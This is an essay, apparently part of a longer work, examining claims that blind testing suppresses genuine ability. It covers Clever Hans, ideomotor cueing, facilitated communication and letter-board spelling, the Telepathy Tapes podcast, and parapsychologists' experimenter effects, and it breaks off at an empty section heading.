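# The objection that blind testing suppresses genuine ability

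## Blind tests, unwitting cues and the objection to them

A blind test checks a claimed ability by keeping the right answer from everyone who could pass it on, whether on purpose or by accident. The psychologist Ray Hyman took part in one such test of applied kinesiology, a method in which a chiropractor pushes on a patient's arm and reads the strength of the resistance as a sign of what is good or bad for the body. The chiropractors believed that the resistance would differ between a "good" sugar and a "bad" one. According to SkepDoc, the sugars came in coded test tubes, and nobody in the room knew which tube held which. When a nurse brought in the key to the code, the resistance turned out to have nothing to do with the sugar. In Hyman's account, quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, the head chiropractor replied that "that is why we never do double-blind testing anymore. It never works!"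 Hyman at first thought he was joking.

The objection is that a failed blind test shows an ability was suppressed rather than absent. Few people put it so baldly, but many make it. They include advocates of facilitated communication (in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand, or holds the letter board, while the two of them spell out messages), psychical researchers, who study telepathy and the like, and people who work with detection dogs. A similar objection now comes up when an AI model fails a test and someone answers that the testers used the wrong prompts or tools. The objection has some merit, since people do freeze in exams and some tests do measure the wrong thing. But someone with no ability would fail in the same way, and might have an equally sincere defender.

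Mistakes here can do serious harm. Education Week (1994) reported that in 1991 American county officials tried to take a 14-year-old girl away from her father because of abuse accusations typed with a facilitator, and that they persisted after a physical examination had found no sign of abuse. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* that a dog that responds to its handler's hunch can lead police into an improper search. A company that mistakes a weak score for a lack of ability may release an AI model that can do more harm than the score suggested. And if the objection is right about some disabled person, rejecting it takes away that person's only means of communicating.

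In a blind trial, a person who could influence the answer does not know it. In an open trial, the setting and kind of question are the same, but that person knows the answer. In a single-blind search with a dog, the handler does not know where the target is, though the assessor does; in a double-blind search, neither knows. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment/Double-Blind Testing*, an entry in the American standards agency's glossary, also requires that neither know whether there is a target. Practice can be looser, as in the double-blind searches that DeChant and colleagues ran, where the experimenter knew where the odour was but stood facing a wall.

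### Clever Hans

Psychologists learned to worry about unwitting cues because of a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame, bread and carrots. By 1904 von Osten was showing Hans daily in a courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten, for nine tenths. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and know the calendar.

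The evidence weighed against fraud, the obvious suspicion. Hans answered strangers even when his master was away, and in September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals and found none. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began proper experiments, which his co-worker Oskar Pfungst conducted and described in a 1907 book. In the English edition, *Clever Hans*, Pfungst (1911) explains that he ran some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did.

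| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word in a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The addition test had the neatest design, because von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Across all the tasks, Hans got 90 to 100% right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst attributed those few correct answers to chance.

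He also alternated the two kinds of trial, so that nobody could blame Hans's failures on tiredness or distress at strange conditions. In one run von Osten, the master Hans trusted, asked about each card twice, first when nobody could see the number and again after he had looked at it. Hans tapped 14 for a hidden 8, then 8 once von Osten had seen the card. For a 4 Hans tapped 8 and then 4, and for a 10 he tapped 17 and then 10.

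That deals with tiredness and the odd surroundings, but not with von Osten's own explanation. He held that Hans could sense when a questioner did not know the answer, and then lost confidence in him and respect for him. If so, Hans would fail blind trials because the questioner's ignorance put him off. No number of further blind trials could distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that Hans needed a signal.

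In another experiment, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and asked him questions to which the questioner knew the answer, sometimes standing where the horse could see him and sometimes not. Hans got 89% right in the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but only two right, or 6%, in the 35 in which he certainly could not. In 11 more trials, Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans saw him. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so their discomfort cannot explain the difference. Neither can contempt for an ignorant questioner, since the questioner always knew the answer.

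The blinders showed that Hans needed to see something, but a determined defender could still say that losing sight of a human upset him, since he strained to see the questioner and tore at the lines when anyone tried to tie him. Pfungst answered this objection by finding the signal. A questioner bent slightly forward after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number the questioner had in mind, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst learned to make these movements on purpose and could then get any of the horse's answers without asking a question, which showed that seeing the movements was enough.

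When Hans failed the first trials with blinders, von Osten was so surprised, and so furious with the horse, that Stumpf expected him to change his mind. By the next day he believed as firmly as ever. Soon afterwards he forbade further experiments, saying their purpose had been to confirm his theories. Pfungst describes him as having ready explanations for Hans's failures. If Hans gave two times two as five, von Osten blamed animal stubbornness, and if a visitor used Latin script, he said Hans would be out of sorts for weeks. Yet Pfungst and Stumpf both judged him honest. He charged no admission, turned down large offers from the stage and had asked for a scientific investigation himself.

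Other defenders blamed the experimenters, claiming they had spoiled a thinking horse by training him to follow signals. The encyclopedia article *Elberfeld Horses* still calls it likely that Pfungst retrained Hans to fit his own theories. Stumpf had answered the charge in December 1904, saying that Hans was solving problems for von Osten as brilliantly as before and that nothing suggested he now did so in a new way. The timing also counts against the charge, because Hans had already failed blind trials in September, weeks before Pfungst worked out what the signals were. The dispute continued after the horse passed to Karl Krall, a jeweller who set out to disprove the explanation by signals. His 1912 book, *Thinking Animals*, drew warm praise from the Nobel laureate Wilhelm Ostwald, according to Skeptical Inquirer (2013).

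### How a helper gives answers without knowing it

Von Osten's honesty makes the case useful because it raises the question of how a person can give away an answer without knowing it. Part of the explanation is the ideomotor effect, in which thinking about a movement can produce a small version of it without intention or awareness. The physiologist William Carpenter described such movements in an 1852 paper, which The Skeptic's Dictionary lists among the early work on the subject.

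At about the same time, Michael Faraday was investigating séances at which tables turned under the sitters' hands. Futility Closet's *Wishful Thinking* (2020) explains that he laid one board on another, ran an upright stalk of hay through both, and had the sitters put their hands on top. The stalk would lean one way if the table moved by itself and carried the hands along, and the other way if the hands were pushing the table. It showed that the sitters were pushing without feeling it.

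Pfungst did something similar in the laboratory with the signals that Hans had used. He played the horse, tapping with his hand while another person concentrated on a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the head movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and none of them worked out what he was watching. In another series, twelve people each thought of one of four or six words, such as "up", "left" or "no", and he named the right one in 73% of 350 trials, far above chance. Even people he told about the movements found them very hard to suppress. Pfungst himself had made them in front of Hans for some time before he noticed them in von Osten.

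An unwitting jerk of the head can cue a horse to stop, and people seem able to type a paragraph just as unwittingly. *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* reports an experiment in which forty college students learned the method from a commercial training video and then facilitated for a woman described to them as disabled and unable to speak, who was in fact the experimenters' accomplice. All forty produced typing and credited her with at least part of it, and most credited her with all of it. Yet 89% produced answers that matched information the experimenters had given them, most of which the woman did not know. Telling the students about the controversy over the method made no difference.

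"Ideomotor" may not be the right word for this. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003), in *Clever Hands*, note that ideomotor movements tend to be small and seldom account for long actions with many stages. They suggest that a facilitator types in the ordinary way but misjudges who is doing the typing. People judge whether an act is their own partly from the situation, which is ambiguous when two people's hands are at one keyboard. A facilitator who already believes that the other person can communicate credits that person with the typing.

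In one experiment, Wegner and colleagues asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions as randomly as they could. The students still answered 82% of easy questions correctly, such as whether a triangle has three sides, compared with 54% of hard ones. They were partly aware of this but underestimated how often they had been right. In later experiments, participants answered on behalf of a partner who, unknown to them, never heard the questions, and they often credited the answers to the partner. Real facilitation differs in that it involves long messages and long relationships, but the experiments do show that wanting not to influence an answer does little to prevent it.

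Dog handlers may unwittingly cue their dogs by hurrying past a spot they believe is empty or lingering where they expect a find, according to the review *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*, and dogs are very good at reading people. Scientific training doesn't eliminate the problem. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that journals were still receiving animal studies in which one person set up the choice, watched the animal make it and recorded the result.

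### Three versions of the objection

The objection rests on a respectable distinction between competence, which is what someone or something is able to do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a nervous student who knows the material but fails the exam and a cheat who passes without knowing it. Defenders of an ability that has failed a test say their subject is like the nervous student. Hans was like the cheat, except that he did not mean to cheat and his teacher helped him unknowingly.

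People who raise this objection give a wide range of reasons why the student might have been nervous, and different evidence would count for or against each one.

The simplest version of the objection is that any test is stressful and stress lowers performance. But an open trial in the same room, with the same observers, is stressful too. If stress were the only cause, scores should also drop in the open trials, so a score that collapses only when the helper doesn't know the answer needs another explanation. This comparison works only if the subject can't tell which trials are blind, because otherwise the subject might dread only those.

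Other defenders say the ability depends on rapport, the trust and ease between the one tested and the helper, and that a stranger or a doubter in the room destroys it. A fair check would include blind trials with the usual helper and sympathetic organisers, and open trials with a known sceptic watching. The evidence from Hans is awkward for both sides, because familiarity did matter to him. He ignored most strangers, and at first only von Osten and one other man could rely on him for answers. Pfungst had to befriend him before getting equally good results. But a real drop in performance with an unfamiliar partner doesn't show whether the animal can think, because the familiar partner may be supplying the signal. One of the two people in the laboratory who never made the head movement could not get a single response from Hans, however often he tried, and a believer might well have said that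 Hans disliked him.

The remaining version of the objection is that the test measures something other than the ability claimed, as when a person who is said to converse fluently has to name an object on demand. Even a calm test among friends could have that fault. Judging this objection requires knowing what the claimant said before the test that the ability included, and whether the one tested can do the same task in an open trial. Von Osten could hardly raise it, since he had said that Hans could read numbers and add them, and Hans did both without trouble whenever the questioner knew the answer. When the claim is vaguer, the best remedy is to let the people who make it choose the task, and then to hide only the answer from the helper.

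## The case made by advocates of facilitated communication

Advocates of facilitated communication have mostly refused blind tests, which hide the answer from the facilitator. The usual blind test is a message-passing test, in which a researcher shows or tells the disabled person something the facilitator does not know and asks the person to spell it. Advocates think these tests are unkind to the people who take them and measure the wrong thing, and they offer other kinds of evidence instead.

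### How the method spread

Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, at first with people who had cerebral palsy. According to *Mixed Messages* (Stock, 2011), people asked from the start who was writing the messages. In the method's first great success, Annie McDonald, one of Crossley's first clients, used facilitation to sue for release from the institution where she lived, and the Supreme Court of Victoria found that the words were her own. The finding rested partly on a message-passing test, in which she spelled words she had been given while her facilitator was absent. She also scored at least average on a court-ordered vocabulary test that she took without help, although the institution had classified her as intellectually disabled. McDonald also had an obvious physical reason for needing help to point.

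In the 1980s Crossley extended the method to autistic people, for whom the physical reason for using it was less clear. Douglas Biklen, an American professor of education, learned it from her in 1988 and 1989 and took it to school districts around Syracuse, New York. He wrote in 1993 that for many students "words and sentences seemed to virtually explode out of them". He thought that autistic people had apraxia, a difficulty with voluntary movement, and that their thinking and language were intact. He believed teachers should presume that a student could communicate. This must have come as a relief to parents. Stock quotes an author who maintained in 1990 that any autistic adult who married and lived a successful life had either been misdiagnosed or had some variant of the disorder.

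Stock accepts that striking results could overturn a theory of autism. But if the method works by easing a movement problem that comes with autism, she asks, why do facilitators also use it with people who have severe intellectual disabilities and no autism? She also notices that Biklen shifts between the duty to presume potential and the conclusion that the student wrote the message. A teacher may be right to act as if a silent child has something to say and still be wrong about who typed a particular sentence.

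Facilitated communication lost much of its following after the 1990s, when most message-passing tests produced evidence against it. In the newer forms, the helper doesn't touch the speller, but holds up a letter board and encourages them with words and gestures. Soma Mukhopadhyay devised one of these, the rapid prompting method, while teaching her autistic son Tito. Elizabeth Vosseller, a former speech-language pathologist who trained under her, founded another, spelling to communicate, which now has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries. Practitioners insist that these methods are unrelated to facilitated communication. But *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes a session in which a 22-year-old woman got stuck after "Donna knows". Mukhopadhyay occasionally tapped under the board or leaned towards a letter,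 and the woman eventually added "caring hurts". Both founders acknowledge that a helper can steer the answers.

### Why advocates reject the tests

A message-passing test takes place because someone doubts the person taking it, and advocates say that nonspeaking people have faced such doubt all their lives. Hardly anyone asks a speaking person to prove that their words are their own. Vosseller points to deaf people who were once dismissed as cognitively impaired. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* (Heyworth, Chan and Lawson, 2022) goes further and calls the usual reading of these tests "epistemological violence", meaning the harm researchers do when they present as fact an interpretation that treats a group as inferior. It argues that a researcher who blames a failed test on the facilitator has already assumed that people who cannot speak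 cannot communicate.

Heyworth and colleagues also give practical reasons why a competent person might fail a blind test. Nonspeaking autistic people may be very anxious, find lights and noises overwhelming, and perform badly for strangers in an unfamiliar room. Pressure can also disrupt the movements needed for pointing. They say that facilitated communication has done better when researchers took steps to reduce these problems, and they object to judging conversation, a social activity, by whether a person can pass on the name of a picture.

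Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, also argue that children who talk get years of practice at telling adults things the adults do not know. Children who do not talk miss this practice, and those who later learn to use a letter board are taught with material the assistant already knows. A message-passing test may therefore be the first time anyone has asked them to tell an adult something the adult does not know. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* compares them with the African American children whom the linguist William Labov studied in the 1960s and 1970s. Standard tests had made those children look deficient in language, but Labov showed that they were highly competent when he tested them in ways that suited them.

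These concerns are reasonable, but anxiety should lower scores in open trials too. It might explain silence or a jumble of letters, but not why someone would correctly spell the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Jaswal and colleagues accept that this has happened and take it as evidence that assistants can influence typists, but they deny that it shows assistants write everything.

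In *The Problem With "Just Point"*, kauferinsights argues that pointing can be hard for people whose comprehension is intact, but grants that this "does not prove authorship on its own". Beals (2026), in *What's wrong with thinking that FC works for some people?*, argues that autistic people have trouble with the social side of pointing and that nobody has shown that the movement itself is the obstacle. This dispute matters less than both sides suppose, because even if the advocates are right about movement, a person's hand should not become harder to control when the facilitator doesn't know the answer.

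The argument from upbringing is stronger, because it concerns the one thing that differs between the two kinds of trial. But it is hard to reconcile with what people are said to spell. Asked to think of something he had to wait for, one of Jaswal's participants answered, "I feel like world is waiting on me". If those words were his, he was telling the assistant something she did not know, as users of these methods do whenever they describe their feelings or write a memoir. Perhaps volunteering a thought is easier than reporting a picture on request. In that case, a few weeks of practice at reporting pictures ought to help, and testing could continue. Labov kept testing the children by finding a better method, in which they still spoke without an adult's help.

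Some advocates object to separating the two people at all. *Falsified Incompetence and Other Lies the Positivists Told Me* treats all expression as something that bodies produce together. On this view, blinding the facilitator breaks the relationship that makes the message possible. But the usual facilitator can take part in a message-passing test, and loses only knowledge of the answer. If the ability disappears with that knowledge, it is very hard to distinguish from receiving cues. The idea of shared authorship doesn't help much in practice either, since, as Stock remarks, philosophers who puzzle over what authorship means still catch their students for plagiarism.

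The remaining argument is ethical and does not depend on how anyone would score. People have a right to refuse to take part in research, and no decent researcher would continue with someone who pushed the board away. A refusal spelled out on the letter board is harder to judge, because it shows what the person wants only if the method works. Escher, in *What's Wrong with Facilitated Communication?*, instead calls it a moral duty to demand proof, given how much harm false messages can do. Jaswal Lab recognises one such harm, that an assistant could abuse someone and then claim that the person had consented. It replies that abusers exploit nonspeaking people anyway, so this is no reason to stop anyone learning to spell. That may be a fair objection to banning the method, but it is a poor reason not to test it.

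Courts may not let advocates decide whether testing takes place. *The Uniquely Human podcast discusses FC promotion at Autism Spectrum News*, a post on a site critical of the method, recounts a six-year lawsuit in which a school district wanted to use message-passing tests to determine whether spelling to communicate was effective. The family's side asked the judge to block the tests, the judge refused, and the two sides settled.

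### Eye tracking in place of a blind test

Heyworth and colleagues count more than 100 peer-reviewed articles that support facilitated communication, against about 40 quantitative studies that do not. Many of the supportive articles analyse the style of the typed text or study videos of people typing, but neither method can easily distinguish a typist's words from those of a facilitator who knows what is going on. A few report that someone typed a fact in daily life that the facilitator seemed not to know, which is more interesting if someone can establish what the facilitator knew. *Why we should not presume competence and reframe facilitated communication* (Beals, 2022) objects to several dozen of Heyworth and colleagues' claims, including some about cueing and message-passing tests.

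The study advocates cite most is by Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues. *Facilitated spelling* (2026), from Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, reports that Jaswal is the father of someone who uses spelling to communicate. His team asked a centre that teaches the letter board to identify skilled users. It found ten, one of whom produced no usable data. The remaining nine were aged 14 to 26 and had used the board for at least two and a quarter years.

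Each of the nine participants wore glasses with one camera facing outward and another trained on the right eye. The same assistant, a woman they all knew, read each of them a text about either the corpse flower or the Polynesian discovery of Hawaii, pausing to ask 24 questions. Some questions called for a spelling or a fact from the text, and others were open-ended, such as what the participant had had to wait for. She held the board upright in front of them without touching them.

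Jaswal and colleagues reasoned that cueing would be slow and lead to many mistakes, because for every letter the assistant would have to signal one of 26 options and the speller would have to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it. They reported that participants spelled faster and with fewer mistakes than this reasoning predicted.

| What the team measured | Average or median | Range across the nine |
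|---|---|---|
| Words spelled correctly | 83% | 71–92% |
| Letters that fitted the word | 94% | 88–97% |
| Time between letters within a word | 0.95 seconds | not given |
| Correct letters looked at before pointing | 71% | 32–99% |
| Time from first look to touch | 0.48 seconds | not given |
| Correct letter among the first two items looked at | 60% | 48–66% |

The nine spellers looked at the correct letter more often than they did in simulations where their glances fell at random. They also slowed down before the first letter of a new word and sped up on pairs of letters that are common in English. For example, "n" and "t" are next to each other on the board, but people moved faster from "n" to "t" than from "t" to "n". Fluent typists who are not autistic show similar patterns. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

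The problem is that the assistant held the letterboard in the air, as Vyse notes in *Of Eye Movements and Autism*, which denies that the study reveals agency. Small movements of the board could guide the speller's finger without the speller looking at her face. Jaswal and colleagues considered whether she simply moved each letter under a passive finger. Spellers looked at letters before touching them, which is evidence against that, but much weaker evidence against a movement of the board that draws the eye and then the hand. People normally look at what they are about to touch, so a half-second lead suggests that the speller aimed at the letter but doesn't show who chose it.

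A cue may not have to single out one letter in 26. After "sunflo", someone who has spelled common words for years has few likely letters left, and a slight tilt or drift of the board could be enough. The rhythm of the spelling doesn't show who was choosing the letters, because the assistant could spell too, and if she was leading, the pauses between words could have been hers. None of this proves that she cued anyone, but the team coded eyes and fingertips and did not track the board or the assistant, so their data can't rule it out.

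Small changes to the study would have let Jaswal's team test whether the answers came from the participants. Each lesson included seven questions with a single correct answer in the text. Someone else could have read the text and asked those questions while the assistant wore headphones and held the same board in the same room. The team could also have put the board on a stand. Jaswal avoided a message-passing test partly because an unfamiliar setting might make participants anxious. In The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research involving minimally verbal autistic people*, Beals asks why the same worry did not apply to strapping eye-tracking gear to participants' heads.

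Another of her criticisms is less persuasive. All but one of the participants could speak in short phrases or sentences, and she argues that anyone who can pronounce words and compose sophisticated answers should be able to say those answers aloud. Advocates would reply that the movement problem affects speech in particular, and that someone who can say a practised phrase may not be able to say a new one.

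Heyworth and colleagues also cite a study that measured the finger movements of typist and facilitator together and found that the typist's finger accelerated towards the letters first. Faraday used a stalk of hay to make a similar check at the séance table. This is a sensible way to check whether a facilitator is pushing, but it cannot detect a facilitator who signals the letter in some other way and lets the typist move.

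Jaswal and colleagues did not claim that all nonspeaking autistic people could learn to use a letter board, and they acknowledged that the assistant sometimes interrupted or said a word aloud before the speller had finished it. But two books about families' experiences cite the study as definitive, according to *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication*, a critical post from a year later.

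### Literacy, and people who type alone

People must be able to spell to write their own messages, and critics often ask where someone who never learned to read at school would have learned to do so. In *Literacy in nonspeaking autistic people*, Jaswal, Lampi and Stockwell (2024) gave 31 autistic teenagers and adults with little or no phrase speech an iPad game in which they tapped targets that pulsed one after another. When the targets spell out a sentence, a player who knows English spelling can anticipate the next letter and tap it sooner. According to Neuroscience News' *Unexpected Literacy Skills in Nonverbal Autism*, a significant portion of the players could predict the letters in sentences.

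This is cleaner evidence than the eye tracking, since the pulsing target showed everyone where to tap and left a helper little to add, but it supports a smaller claim. In Jaswal Lab's *Jaswal et al. (2024)*, Jaswal says the study was "not about authenticating any method of communication". Beals replies in *Illusions of literacy in nonspeaking autistic people* that the players used spelling to communicate, that the game copied the layout of the letter board, and that there are much simpler ways to find out whether someone can read. Years of pointing to letters in the right order might teach a person which letter tends to come next, no matter who chose the letters. Stephen Camarata, a speech scientist at Vanderbilt University, told The Transmitter that many autistic people are fascinated by letters but may understand little or nothing of what they read.

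People who have gone on to type alone are a better argument. Tito Mukhopadhyay moved from his mother's letter board to writing and typing by himself and published an autobiography at 11. Jaswal and his co-authors say they know several independent typists, meaning people who type without anyone touching them or the keyboard, and that MIT recently accepted one of them. Even Helen Tager-Flusberg of Boston University, who complains that proponents don't want objective tests, wrote in 2026 that she had met several nonspeaking autistic people who type independently.

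Beals thinks Tager-Flusberg is mistaken about at least some of the typists she has defended. She says a helper who sits beside the typist can still give cues, even when the keyboard is flat on a table. One of those typists, Grant Blasko, spoke at a 2023 research workshop through a tablet and appeared to get occasional help from someone off-screen. Connie Kasari, who organised the workshop with Tager-Flusberg, said she had held long online conversations with him and the other typist beforehand without a facilitator present. Howard Shane, who ran message-passing tests in the 1990s, resigned from the group and called for a double-blind test of Blasko. *ASHA 2025* reports that an audience member at a conference asked the critics about other typists and named Jordyn Zimmerman. Beals says that Zimmerman types independently but did not learn to through facilitated communication, and is not really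 a nonspeaker.

Some people probably do learn to type alone, and it would be unreasonable to demand that they all prove it before anyone listens to them. Yet they would have the least to fear from a blind test, because a person who can type without a helper can type about something no helper has seen. Their success doesn't show who wrote what other people spell with a helper, or even what they themselves spelled with one years earlier, since someone could learn to spell while a helper was still choosing the letters. Learning to type alone also appears to be rare. Mukhopadhyay, who has trained thousands of nonspeakers, said that only about 15 had gone on to write or type on a keyboard on their own.

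### The 2026 commentary and the method's new standing

In January 2026 the journal *Autism Research* published a commentary by Jaswal and four co-authors that called for more study of assisted ways to teach typing. "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind," they wrote, as The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reported in May. They also thought it too early for a randomised trial. They wanted first to study people who now type independently, then use what those people say to write a teaching manual, and only then test the manual's method in a trial.

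This order makes some sense, since a trial needs a well-defined method to test, but it leaves families relying on the messages for years before anyone checks them. In *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, a letter to the journal, Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026) disputed the commentary's accuracy. Jaswal and his co-authors replied to their critics that anyone unmoved by independent typists would probably not change their mind over a message-passing study either. They may be right about their most committed opponents, but parents, teachers and judges also have to decide whom to believe, and many of them haven't made up their minds.

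David Amaral, the editor who invited the commentary, went to a conference of letter-board and keyboard users in the summer of 2025 to see whether their facilitators were manipulating them. He came away with the impression that there was little or no manipulation, but admitted that he was no expert and that this was only an anecdote. The thirteen men who watched Clever Hans in 1904 also found no signals, although the horse was later shown to be responding to unintentional cues. Unlike the commentary, Amaral supported message passing, telling The Transmitter that it was "a very reasonable strategy" as long as the sample was large enough to show that the method works for some people and not for others. Such testing would avoid dismissing everyone because of a poor average, although each person would need several attempts, on different days, before a failure meant much. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist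 at the University of Cambridge who worries about underestimating nonspeaking people, is already running blinded tests.

Jaswal also objects to how critics decide what counts as evidence. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026) found no published study that met its standard for testing authorship. He compared it to a review of whether babies know that hidden objects still exist, limited to studies of six-month-olds reaching for them. Such a review might find nothing, though other methods have shown that babies of that age do know. He is right that an ability can be tested in more than one way, but any method has to prevent the helper from supplying the answer, and his eye tracking did not.

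The newer methods have gained ground without the tests. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association still discourages their use, but The Transmitter reported that more than 100 clinics and schools now teach them. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several advocates, including two nonspeakers, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which helps set federal research priorities. In April *Upward Bound*, by Woody Brown, an autistic man who communicates through a letter board his mother holds, became a New York Times bestseller and started an argument about who wrote it. New York has been debating a bill that would make assisted spelling a legal right, and Autism Spectrum News' *Summer 2026* (2026) opened with an article predicting that nonspeakers "will win rights to communicate". The family of the woman who spelled "caring hurts" came to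 Mukhopadhyay after hearing about spelling on *The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that credits some autistic spellers with reading minds.

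## The case made by psychical researchers

The makers of *The Telepathy Tapes* believe that the nonspeaking people it features can read minds, while critics of facilitated communication attribute the results to cueing. Ky Dickens, a documentary filmmaker, launched the podcast in September 2024, and for several weeks it had more listeners than any other in the United States or Britain, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *The Telepathy Tapes*. In a typical test, a researcher picks a word, number or picture at random and shows it only to a parent or teacher. The nonspeaking person then spells or types it. Asterisk's *Paradigm Shifted* points out that the caregivers stayed with the spellers, knew the answers and cheered them on.

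These were open trials, so the answers could have come from the parent, as some had come from facilitators in message-passing tests. Weiler and Woollacott (2025), in *Rethinking Communication and Consciousness*, defend the podcast, though they grant that its tests fell "outside of traditional academic experimental designs". According to Psi Encyclopedia's summary, they also suggest that some apparent facilitator influence in the old tests may have been telepathy. But cueing and telepathy would produce the same result whenever the helper knows the answer, so more tests of that kind can't distinguish between them.

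Weiler and Woollacott count nine podcast participants who typed with no physical support, twelve who spelled on a letter board without being touched, and only one who needed a light touch. This is a fair reply to the suspicion that a helper pushed their hands, but it does little to address the possibility that a parent glanced at the right key or made an encouraging noise at the right moment. The horse Clever Hans picked up cues from his questioners without being touched.

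Jeff Tarrant, a psychologist who recorded brain waves for the podcast, says he saw five nonspeakers reach near-perfect accuracy with random words and numbers. An ability that strong could be tested in one afternoon, with hardly any need for statistics. Success with the parent in another building, and nobody near the speller who knew the words, would be very good evidence for it. *Non-Speaker Telepathy*, a web summary of the research, describes roughly similar pilot trials, which Julia Mossbridge, Tarrant and a colleague reported in 2025. Several nonspeakers reportedly gave accurate descriptions of stories that a sender was reading in a separate room. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the person beside the speller knew the story, and on who judged the descriptions, since a loose description can fit many stories.

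Mossbridge said in January 2026 that results from formal trials would follow in April, but no controlled trial appears to have come out by November. That month, in *Telepathy in Nonspeaking Autism*, Woollacott (2026) described the firsthand accounts and case studies she had presented in a conference talk on the subject in October.

The podcast's own sessions count against the idea that a sceptical tester's disbelief would block the telepathy. Dickens brought along a cameraman whom she called "a huge skeptic, a materialist", according to a critique from McGill University, and the podcast still reported astonishing accuracy. If his disbelief didn't interfere, it is hard to see why it would interfere for a sceptical tester to hide the answer.

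### Sheep, goats and gifted experimenters

The idea that doubt interferes with psychic ability is much older than the podcast. Psychical researchers, most of whom now call themselves parapsychologists, use "psi" for supposed telepathy, clairvoyance, precognition and effects of mind on matter. In the 1940s the American psychologist Gertrude Schmeidler began dividing her participants into "sheep", who thought psi might work in her experiment, and "goats", who did not. She reported that sheep scored a little above chance and goats a little below it.

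A person with no psi should score at chance, and nobody can reliably score below chance without some information about the right answer. So the theory implies that the goats, who doubt psi, also have it and unknowingly use it to miss. The theory also lets believers explain why a whole group might score exactly at chance, since the sheep's hits and the goats' misses may have cancelled out.

Other parapsychologists emphasise the experimenter's influence. J. B. Rhine, who made card guessing a laboratory method, thought an experimenter had to create the right psychological conditions for psi. Rhea White reviewed the early studies in 1977 and concluded that a good relationship between experimenter and subject favoured success. Adrian Parker also held that some experimenters help psi while others inhibit it. Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research* calls the lead researcher's identity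 the best single predictor of a psi experiment's outcome, though it acknowledges that nobody has checked this with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the studies.

Some parapsychologists think this happens because certain experimenters are better at putting people at ease and making them confident. Others think experimenters unintentionally use psi themselves and so get the results they hope for.

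People who hold these views don't think they are making excuses, because experimenters affect their participants in ordinary psychology too. A bored or frightened person, for example, can do worse on a memory test. The claim also predicts that two experimenters who follow the same procedure will get different results, which anyone can measure. That makes it better than von Osten's explanations for his horse's failures, which he thought up afterwards. But when ordinary psychologists find that results depend on the experimenter, they usually suspect that he is giving something away, and they try to keep him from knowing the answers or replace him with a computer. A parapsychologist who wants a warm experimenter in the room has to make sure that the experimenter doesn't know the target.

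Researchers have tested the milder explanation by changing how experimenters behave or what they and their participants expect. Psi Encyclopedia describes six such efforts.

| Year | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A friendly or an unfriendly experimenter | Above chance with the friendly one, below chance with the unfriendly one |
| 1976 | Student experimenters told to expect hits or misses | Scores followed the expectation in both of two studies |
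| 1985 | A warm or a cold experimenter | Guesses matched the symbols next to the target more often with the warm one |
| 1999 | Rapport beforehand, or instructions from a computer | No effect, and slightly better scores with the computer |
| 2002 | A note saying that the experimenter usually got good results, or chance results | No effect |
| 2008 | Participants told that earlier results were good, or at chance | Slightly higher after good news, but not significantly |

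The three older studies found a difference, but the three newer ones did not. Six studies are not many, but a robust effect of warmth should still have appeared in the 1990s. One exception is a 2003 experiment in which the same task was given by nine experimenters who believed in the paranormal and five who did not. Participants tried to concentrate on a candle and pressed a button when distracted. At certain times, a helper watching by video tried to aid them from a distance. Participants did better than chance with the believers, and significantly better than with the disbelievers.

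Schmeidler also tried to find out what successful experimenters were like. In 1981 she and a colleague showed 24 students short videotapes of five parapsychologists who usually got positive results and five who usually did not. The students rated the successful ones as warmer, more playful and less tense. When other researchers showed six of the same tapes to 133 students, the successful experimenters again seemed more enthusiastic and less cold, but they also seemed more nervous and less poised. Even a consistent difference would be weak evidence that warm experimenters bring out psychic ability, because success may make experimenters enthusiastic, and enthusiastic experimenters may be less careful.

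Evidence for the more radical explanation has to come from experimenters who never meet the participants. In 1953 Donald West and G. W. Fisk reported an experiment in which they posted sealed packs of cards to people who guessed the order. The guesses were well above chance for the packs Fisk prepared and close to chance for West's. Fisk was already known for getting positive results and West for not getting them. Fisk's charm can hardly explain the difference, since the participants had only a sealed pack in front of them. Fisk's mind could have influenced their guesses, or something could have been wrong with how he prepared or handled his packs.

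### Two experimenters in one laboratory

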